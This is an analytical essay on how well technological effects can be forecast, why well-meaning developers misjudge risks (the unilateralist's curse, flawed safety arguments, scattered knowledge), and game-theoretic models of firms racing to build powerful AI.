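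The evidence is thin, however. Only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists, and only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues admit to posing easy questions about "a placid period of history." They also calculated that if someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the other forecasters, because they had thought this less likely. Experts can therefore be more accurate for decades by giving a low probability to a disaster that has not happened yet.

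Nuclear weapons are also unusually easy to track. A few governments decide whether to build them, the programmes take years, and the factories are hard to hide. Forecasts of nuclear weapons therefore don't show that anyone could have predicted, 25 years ahead, which families would buy smartphones and how they would use them.

### What it does to society

Forecasts of political and economic change have a poorer record, though not as poor as people often say. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts, mostly for the next five years or less. The experts struggled to beat informed people from other fields, or a simple rule that assumed past frequencies would continue. Journalists reported this as showing that experts do no better than dart-throwing chimps, which Tetlock and colleagues say the book did not show. The book also provided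 little evidence about the long run, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Ten years later Tetlock still wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

The nuclear results are some evidence against that, but the border results are closer to what he expected. Specialists did no better than other forecasters on borders, and both groups' errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons as the forecasts looked further ahead. When borders did change within 25 years, the specialists had given the change an average probability of only 37%. Secessions depend on how large numbers of people influence one another, and according to the argument from complexity, prediction should fail in such cases.

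Totals that change slowly are easier to forecast. In the sample that Mullins checked, 41% of forecasts about population succeeded, compared with 18% of forecasts about the economy. Most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born, whereas nothing comparable fixes the size of an economy. The economic forecasts also relied heavily on scenarios, a method that did poorly in general, so the subject may not fully explain their low success rate.

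Hardly any of these forecasts were about a particular technology's effects on society. The nearest is a 1981 exercise on mental health care, which Kott and Perconti describe. The forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen within thirty years and that nine others would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The result is mildly encouraging, but it comes from one small exercise in one profession.

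On this record, how far ahead a forecast can be trusted depends on what it predicts. If a capability would continue an established trend, it is reasonable to trust a forecast that it will exist in 20 or 30 years, but not the exact date. No one has shown that they can forecast how many people will use a technology more than about ten years ahead. Population can be forecast a couple of decades ahead. There is no good evidence that anyone can foresee how a technology will change an economy or a political system beyond about five years.

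### Amara's claim

People often explain errors of this kind with a remark by Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group. He said we tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978 and quotes a similar saying that the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider called a modern maxim in 1965. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says it is unclear when or in what context Amara said it.

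The usual explanation is economic. According to Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, engineers forget how long buyers take to fit a new product into their budgets, habits and contracts, and then fail to see how the resulting changes build on one another. Napster showed in 1999 that people wanted music over the internet, but record companies, courts and software firms took years to work out how to sell it. Streaming then changed how people find music as well as how they buy it.

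People who expect steady growth from something that compounds can make both of Amara's errors, overestimating its effect in the short run and underestimating it in the long run. Suppose a technology's effect starts at 1 unit and doubles every three years, while the public expects 5 units after one year, 10 after two, and so on. After six years the public expects 30 units and gets 4. After 21 years it expects 105 and gets 128.

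Amara's remark that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run holds only for technologies that keep growing, which are the ones people remember when they quote him. Kahn and Wiener overestimated human hibernation in both the short and the long run. The remark also doesn't define how long the short run is or whose estimates it covers, so its defenders can nearly always find a date at which it holds.

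A proper test of Amara's claim would take forecasts of the size of a technology's effect, made at the same time for an early and a late date, and compare both with what happened. The closest studies instead examine forecasts of when events would happen. If Amara's claim held for dates, forecasters would expect events too early in short-range forecasts and too late in long-range ones. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. Mullins found the same for forecasts of ten years or more, with no trend toward either error as the forecasts reached further ahead.

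That counts somewhat against Amara, but these averages include only events that had happened. In the 1964 RAND report, 19 of the expert forecasts had come true by the time she checked, on average six years sooner than the experts had said. Judged by those 19 alone, the experts would seem to have underestimated the long run, but roughly 40 other forecasts had not come true.

### Forecasts of AI

Computing has usually been the easiest field to forecast, but forecasters have recently badly underestimated progress in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament on threats to human survival for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially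 about AI in the long run. The two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the tournament's forecasts that had come due. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. On three standard tests of AI systems, the specialists had given probabilities of 21% to 44% to the scores that AI reached, and the superforecasters 7% to 20%.

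Specialists did better on AI, although across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. Their better record on AI does not show that they are also right about the danger, because the institute found no relationship between people's short-run accuracy and how much long-run risk they saw. Among Tetlock's nuclear forecasters, the specialists were better judges of the first 25 years, but in 1997 they put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within a century at 40%, close to everyone else's 42%. A good record cannot settle a disagreement about 2100 if the people with good records disagree with one another or agree with those who have worse ones.

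Forecasters also tend to misjudge how risk adds up over time. If the chance of a disaster is 10% in every five-year period, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people in Tetlock's study who began with a probability of 10% or more gave later figures that were too low by this formula, as if they had stayed too close to their first estimate. Nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

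The social effects of AI are harder still to forecast, partly because they are hard to measure even as they happen. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. It found almost no effect on pay or hours, and ruled out an average effect of more than 1%.

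Both findings could be true. The countries differ, and an average over workers of all ages can hide a fall among the youngest. A relative fall also doesn't prove that jobs were lost, because young people who would have become programmers may have found other work. Companies also cut hiring after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates, and no one can observe the same labour market without AI. Three years later, no one could have confidently scored a 2022 forecast that AI would reduce youth employment.

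### Warnings and false alarms

Regulators usually need to know whether to believe a particular warning, not everything a technology will do. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency, collects cases in which people warned of harm and governments were slow to act. The first volume, from 2001, has 14 case studies, including asbestos, benzene and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The second, from 2013, added many more. The delays were often very long. For example, a British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999.

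The volumes are good evidence that early warnings can be right and that governments can ignore them for decades. They don't show how often warnings are right, because most of the cases the agency chose had turned out badly. An editor who collected 20 correct warnings would produce the same book whether they were the only correct ones among 100 or among 1,000, but a regulator should treat the next warning very differently in those two situations.

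In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a minor or nonexistent risk. They accepted only four as genuine false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and the reaction to a maize disease. In other cases the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or regulators had never acted.

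Hansen and colleagues show that critics' favourite examples of false alarms are mostly bad ones, but their figure of four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. The 88 were cases that critics of regulation had chosen to complain about, not a sample of all warnings. False warnings that regulators ignored are not counted, and there may be a great many of those. Unsettled cases are not counted as false alarms either, and regulation itself tends to keep a case unsettled, because once a product is off the market people stop being exposed to it and researchers lose the evidence that might have cleared it.

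Most of the agency's successful warnings were also reports of illness that factory inspectors and doctors could already see, not forecasts like those in the other studies here. The ozone warning was an exception. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the damage from how the chemicals behave, eleven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. They could do this because the harm followed from known chemistry and did not depend on how millions of people would respond to a new product.

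## How honest misjudgment alone produces dangerous releases

A developer with good intentions can release a harmful product by misjudging it, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will do so. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They find that too many harmful releases occur even when everyone involved wants only the common good and nobody leans towards optimism.

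### One mistaken developer is enough

Let *V* be a product's true value to society, which is negative if the product does more harm than good. Each developer estimates *V* with an independent random error and releases the product if the estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, a single developer releases a harmful product with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of *N* developers releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

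Suppose a product's true value is −1 and each developer's estimate of it has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases the product only if its error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer releases it is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten. As more developers make estimates, the average tends towards the true value, but the highest estimate tends to rise further above it. The highest estimate determines whether the product is released, just as the highest bid determines who wins an auction, which is why auction winners often overpay.

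Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have imported rabbits, but we don't know how many had considered it and decided against it. The hydrogen bomb fits the model more closely, because four governments were thought to know how it worked and each had chosen to keep the secret. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

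The figures above assume that developers make independent errors, but developers who read the same papers and run the same tests will often make the same mistakes. The table shows the chance that someone releases the product worth −1, depending on how strongly the errors correlate and on whether developers act separately or average their estimates and decide together.

| Correlation between developers' errors | Five act separately | Ten act separately | Five pool estimates | Ten pool estimates |
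|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 82% | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 70% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.77 | 32% | 39% | 13% | 13% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Pooling works very well when errors are independent, because the group goes wrong only if its average error is above +1. A majority vote among five independent developers does nearly as well, with a 3% chance of a bad release. Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make pooling and voting less effective. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an idea of realistic values. It compared the errors of three AI models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If developers all came to rely on such models for advice, they would disagree less often, but a second opinion would be much less useful.

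Developers who cannot talk to one another can still set a stricter standard. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if products vary in value about as much as the estimates err, each of two developers should release a product only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. With four developers, the stricter standard cuts the chance that any of them releases the product worth −1 from 50% to 9%. But to set this standard, each developer has to know roughly how many others there are.

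*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that fully rational developers would be cautious without being told to be. A developer's choice matters only if nobody else releases the product, and in that case the others have presumably judged it harmful. Suppose a product is as likely to be good as harmful, and each of five developers judges it correctly 75% of the time. A developer that judges the product good should reason that its choice matters only if the other four judged it harmful, in which case the chance that the product is good is 1 in 28.

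But if all five hold back for this reason, their silence no longer reveals what they think, and each has grounds to trust its own assessment again. In the stable solution, developers with favourable assessments release the product only some of the time. With 15 developers, each should do so about 15% of the time. A bad product then comes out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acts on their own assessment and under 2% if they vote. Rational caution therefore helps, but much less than voting does. The post also cites research showing that firms allow for the winner's curse impressively well in federal auctions. But a firm that overbids loses its own money and can learn from that, while the makers of a harmful product may get only one chance to learn.

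History seems to count against the curse. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them, but reply that people may remember the successes better, and that the curse may have offset an excessive deference to authority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up their concession. The model suggests a further answer. If a product is truly worth +1, five developers acting separately will almost certainly release it, while a single developer deciding for everyone would release it only 84% of the time. Separate decisions therefore raise the chance of releasing a good product by 16 percentage points and a bad one by 42. They are better overall if good products outnumber bad ones by more than about 2.6 to one, which may well have been true of most inventions. If the bad products are ten times as harmful and the errors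 in judging them ten times as large, the ratio has to be 26 to one.

If incentives are the cause, more developers also mean more dangerous releases, because each has more rivals to fear. The two explanations differ over what happens when developers share their evidence but the payoffs stay the same. Under the curse, the one optimist sees its mistake and holds back. If incentives are the cause, sharing evidence changes little, because the developer already knew enough. In 1974 American microbiologists paused their work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers together, and the following year they agreed on safety guidelines. One would expect this of people who were mainly unsure of the facts.

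### The people who enter a field expect it to go well

People who expect a technology to fail or do harm are unlikely to found a company to build it, so developers tend to be more optimistic about it than others who considered building it. Bostrom and colleagues touch on this when they ask who should vote on a risky project. Some people lack the means to carry out the project only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea, so a vote that leaves them out is biased in the project's favour.

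Suppose 1,000 qualified people consider building the product worth −1, with the same errors as before. Their estimates are right on average, but only the roughly 159 people with positive estimates start companies. These founders' estimates average about +0.5. If they vote on whether to build the product, they will unanimously favor it, and if they pool their estimates, they will get about +0.5 again. Pooling protects against the curse only if it includes the people who stayed out.

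If the product were instead worth +1, about 841 people would found companies, and they would also be unanimous. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing from agreement among developers. The number of well-informed people who looked at the project and declined is more informative.

Some people also leave a project after joining because they come to doubt it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat set off Britain's atomic bomb project in 1939 by telling colleagues about his work on chain reactions, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American bomb project, because he came to think he had overestimated the German threat. When a doubter like Rotblat leaves, the remaining staff are more confident on average, even though none of them has changed their mind.

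This argument rests on how selection works, not on measurements of what founders believe. The effect should be weaker where people join mainly for the pay or the scientific interest, and some may join because they think a technology is dangerous and want to make it safer. But if selection is at work, developers will be more optimistic than equally informed outsiders, even in private, and will have been so before they had money at stake. If incentives are the explanation, developers' private estimates of the risk could be the same as everyone else's. Optimism that appears only after someone has a stake in the company is more likely to be a belief distorted by self-interest.

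### When the safety calculation is wrong

A developer can also go wrong by trusting a careful risk assessment. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, their answer holds only if their argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument being sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

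Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure. If the experts had said 10%, the same chance of a flaw would barely change the estimate. The correction matters mainly when experts claim that a catastrophe is almost impossible.

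Ord and colleagues think one in 1,000 is, if anything, too low for the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if readers checked all journals as closely as the best ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They divide possible errors into three kinds. Engineers can miscalculate, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Scientists can build a model that leaves out something important. The theory of the day can also be incomplete. Before anyone knew about radioactive heating, for example, Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years.

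The weak point in the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which hardly anyone knows how to estimate. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the overall probability of catastrophe is only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is the hardest number to estimate, but say that experts who want to rely on a tiny value should have to argue for it. They deny that their reasoning would forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can describe how a falling pencil would destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do that than holding on to it.

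One example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Some people feared that it could create a kind of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion for each year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the safety argument. The analysts had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. The corrected estimate was even lower, so this gap turned out to be harmless.

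AI companies and regulators face the same problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that confidence can fall towards zero when a conclusion depends on many independent claims all being true. If there are 20 such claims, each 95% certain, the chance that all hold is 36%. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is faulty, so this does not imply a 64% chance of harm. Several independent arguments for the same conclusion help more than one longer argument, because if one fails, the others still support the conclusion.

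Two calculations by American bomb scientists had very different outcomes, although the scientists had strong reasons to get the answer right in both cases. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*). Hans Bethe did not believe it "from the first minute" (Nautilus, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*), and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later re-examined the question, deliberately choosing assumptions that made ignition more likely. They found no danger, because the hot air would still lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. Even so, their 1946 report, written a year after the first bomb test, called for more work because the argument was complex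 and the experimental evidence was thin. Later calculations have confirmed their conclusion.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the scientists expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Only 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which the designers were counting on, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. Their model left out the reaction of the rest, lithium-7, which Ord and colleagues say supplied most of the energy. The designers wanted the right answer, since they were running the test to collect data and their own colleagues were nearby. But they needed a best estimate, and their model had no safety margin to make up for the missing reaction. The scientists who studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere needed only to show that it could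 not, so they could overestimate every danger and still reach their conclusion.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) show in *Castle Bravo* that two weeks before the test, its designers told the scientific leaders that 15 megatons was possible and that safety plans should allow for it, so the test was not the simple case of ignorance it is often cited as. Fallout overexposed about 665 islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that it would have reached them even at the expected yield, because a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of about the same size. At a briefing the night before, officers had specifically considered the nearest inhabited atoll and decided that the winds were too slow to carry fallout there.

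The planners also knew that exploding the device on a barge would reduce local fallout, but they put it on a reef because their instruments needed solid ground. The misjudged yield was an honest mistake, but in choosing the reef they knowingly put the islanders at greater risk to get better data. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the device, so his account is not neutral, though the warning about 15 megatons comes from a telegram sent before the test.

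Honest errors in estimating risk should fall on both sides of the truth. If incentives distort the estimates, the errors should mostly favour going ahead, and people inside the organisation should privately give higher risk estimates than the ones it publishes. A fair test would include the assessments of rejected projects as well as approved ones. Managers approve the projects with low estimated risks, so the approved ones will include more than their share of underestimates even if every assessor is honest.

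### Knowledge that nobody puts together

In the food additive example, the managers either knew about the harm or did not. In a large organisation, different people may each know part of it. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, imagines an insurance company whose data engineer adds information about customers' neighbourhoods to a pricing model. The engineer knows that these data closely track race and income, the actuaries know that the model sets prices for health and life insurance, and the lawyers know that many places forbid pricing by race. The marketing staff advertise the company's fairness, and the managers want to avoid using stand-ins for race. No one wants to discriminate, but the company ends up charging people partly according to their race.

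Gogoll gives three reasons why people do not combine what they know. The knowledge is spread across different jobs, and much of it is hard to write down. Engineers also see neighbourhood data as a way to improve predictions, so it may not occur to them that there is anything to report. And if an engineer does object, colleagues may treat her as an expert on the software but not on fairness. They may ask for a statistical test, or pass the question to lawyers who do not understand the system and can only advise her to proceed with caution.

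Gogoll illustrates the combined effect with a decision that raises ten ethical issues. Someone in the organisation has the facts needed to see six of them, staff recognise three, and only one affects the decision. The numbers are invented, but we can use them to examine his claim that no single remedy is enough. Suppose a remedy fixes one stage completely and leaves the proportions at the other two unchanged. If someone had the facts for all ten issues, the number affecting the decision would rise from 1 to 1.7. If staff recognised every issue they had the facts for, it would rise to 2. If managers acted on every issue that staff recognised, it would rise to 3. That last remedy helps the most in this example, but seven of the ten issues would still not affect the decision.

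Gogoll goes further, arguing that the way companies organise software development blocks ethical development. That seems too strong, since he accepts that experienced engineers often know both how a system works and who uses it. But he adds that they may still miss the ethical issue because they are so used to thinking in engineering terms, and that the company loses their knowledge when they leave.

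Economists usually explain hidden information inside companies by conflicts of interest, in which employees keep quiet because speaking up would hurt them. In Gogoll's example, the engineer would gladly tell the managers, and they would gladly listen, but the engineer does not know what to disclose. Rewarding disclosure would therefore do little. It would help more to have people who understand the system work alongside people who understand its users. If the problem is scattered knowledge, companies should also miss improvements that would benefit their users, as Gogoll says they do. A company that keeps overlooking harms to other people but rarely overlooks a chance of profit probably has an incentive problem.

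Honest misjudgment is not always easy to separate from the effects of incentives. Gogoll includes cases in which staff stay silent because they expect managers to ignore or punish them, which is itself a response to incentives. In other cases staff speak up and managers overrule them, as happened before the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger.

Scattered knowledge also makes internal documents harder to interpret. A memo that describes the harm proves that someone in the organisation knew about it, but such a memo could exist whether or not the release was an honest misjudgment. An investigator also needs to find out whether the people who approved the release had read the memo, whether they understood it, and what they did next.

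## How incentives lead well-informed developers to take too much risk

A developer can know exactly how dangerous its product is and still spend too little on safety, because it pays for the precautions while other people bear most of the harm. Competition makes this worse, since a rival may finish while the developer is still testing. Most of the recent models of such races are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do.

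### One firm that bears part of the harm

The food additive company could only sell or not sell, but most developers can also choose how much to spend on safety. Suppose an accident would do 100 units of harm, and a firm that spends *x* units on safety cuts the probability of an accident to 1/(1 + *x*). A firm that would bear all the harm does best by spending 9 units, which leaves a 10% chance of an accident. A firm that would bear only 4 units of the harm does best by spending 1, which leaves a 50% chance. Safety spending and expected harm then add up to 51 units instead of 19. The firm has no rivals and knows all the figures, so more research on accidents would not change its decision.

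The share of harm that a firm bears varies with the kind of accident. Customers will abandon an unreliable product, but no company could pay for more than a tiny part of a global disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is often hard to separate from product quality, so competition should push AI companies to prevent many kinds of accident. But it argues that they neglect research on rare catastrophes.

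Rivalry is a separate incentive to take risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the harm a firm imposes on others and the contest for the prize as different causes of racing. Making a firm pay for accidents deals with the harm, but the firm may still fear that a rival will take the prize.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

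A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. Enmity is 0 if the team does not mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. These two effects cancel when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses full safety.

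Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more of them. With *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams would be completely safe, but five would choose a safety level of 0.4, so a disaster would happen 60% of the time.

Now suppose that every team knows every capability, and the best team leads the next by *Δ*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*. The runner-up's expected payoff would then be about *s* − *Δ*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *Δ*/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If the two teams are almost equally capable, this limit is close to zero.

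The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas, with *µ* at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Teams that know they are almost level have a strong reason to cut corners. Teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, have less reason to do so, because they may be far ahead or far behind, where cutting corners would gain them nothing. In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any capabilities, but it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and *µ* of 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public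 and 78% if each team knows only its own.

When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also lower the risk. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The teams do not know one another's abilities, but they all know exactly how risky each safety level is, so the result does not support hiding evidence of danger. Racing also leaves the teams worse off by their own standards. In a race between two teams with enmity of 1 and public capabilities, each team expects a payoff of 0.29 before capabilities are known, compared with 0.5 if both had to be completely safe. Both would therefore gain from an enforceable safety rule.

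### Why firms race for a prize that is not worth winning

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. In their model, if the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Part of the reason is probably the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that a firm benefits from its safety spending only if it wins.

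Once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), a news report from her university's public policy school, that because other firms are racing and a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it raced, the firm may as well try to win.

For example, suppose success is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 20, and AGI has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. The winner expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and a firm that loses or stays out expects −8. Two evenly matched firms that both race expect −5 each. A firm that drops out while the other carries on in the same way expects −8, so neither leaves. Yet both would get 0 if nobody built AGI.

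In this example, dropping out could still make sense if it made the remaining firm careful enough to bring the risk down from 40% to below 25%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they may use part of the extra resources to make AGI safer. Above the critical number, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Limiting firms' computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few firms. The result depends on how firms divide their budgets, which outsiders could check if companies disclosed how much computing power and staff time they devote to safety.

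### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous catastrophe would not deter the racers. Two players can each deploy AGI at a cost of *I*. It works with probability *π* and creates value *V*, of which the player who did not deploy gets a share *S*. If it fails, both players lose *D*. The player who deploys first, the leader, and the other player, the follower, therefore expect

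Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. But deploying is worth more than nothing only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the values of *V* between these two thresholds the suicide region.

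Suppose the leader pays *I* = 10 to deploy, and deployment is safe with probability *π* = 80%. If it is safe, only the leader gains *V*. If it isn't, both players lose *D* = 100. Players want to lead once *V* is above 12.5, though deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only above 37.5. If *V* is 20, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20, so each tries to deploy first. Doubling *D* raises the upper threshold to 62.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region between them.

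Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country can avoid the disaster by not striking. There, *D* counts only against striking first, so a larger *D* deters a first strike.

Even a leader who deploys only when its own expected payoff is positive deploys too readily, because the other player also loses *D* in a catastrophe. Counting both losses raises the threshold in the example from 37.5 to 62.5. The right threshold for society would be higher still, since most of the people who would suffer are not players.

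A player who thinks its own safety work is better has a further reason to hurry. If it believes its AI would work 80% of the time and its rival's 70%, being first is worth an extra 0.1 × 100 = 10, an amount that grows with *D*. The people who fear a catastrophe most may therefore have the strongest reason to race. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

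Tan's main result depends on treating the rival's deployment as the default, on the grounds that the race is already under way. If neither player deploys, both get 0, which is better than the leader's −14, so a player in the suicide region who was sure its rival would hold back would hold back too. A larger catastrophe doesn't deter players who have given up on restraint, but it increases the range of cases in which players who trusted each other would hold back.

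### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In a stag hunt, each player does better by showing restraint if the other does, and by defecting if the other defects. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only rabbits alone. Commentators on AI often say that companies or countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, derives the conditions under which this is true.

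Suppose that successfully building a powerful AI is worth *W* to the winner and −*W* to the loser, and that with probability *q* the builder loses control of its AI, causing a catastrophe worth −*D* to both. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so *W* and −*W* average to zero and each expects −*qD*. If only one builds, it expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* and the other expects −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

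If the other player builds, building is always better, because −*qD* is more than −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. If the other player holds back, building is better only if (1 − *q*)*W* exceeds *qD*, or equivalently if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 50% if *D* equals *W*, 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1% if *D* is 99 times *W*. The table shows one player's payoffs when *W* is 10 and *D* is 90.

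| What happens | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| This player builds alone | +5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the other player builds | −14 | −26 |

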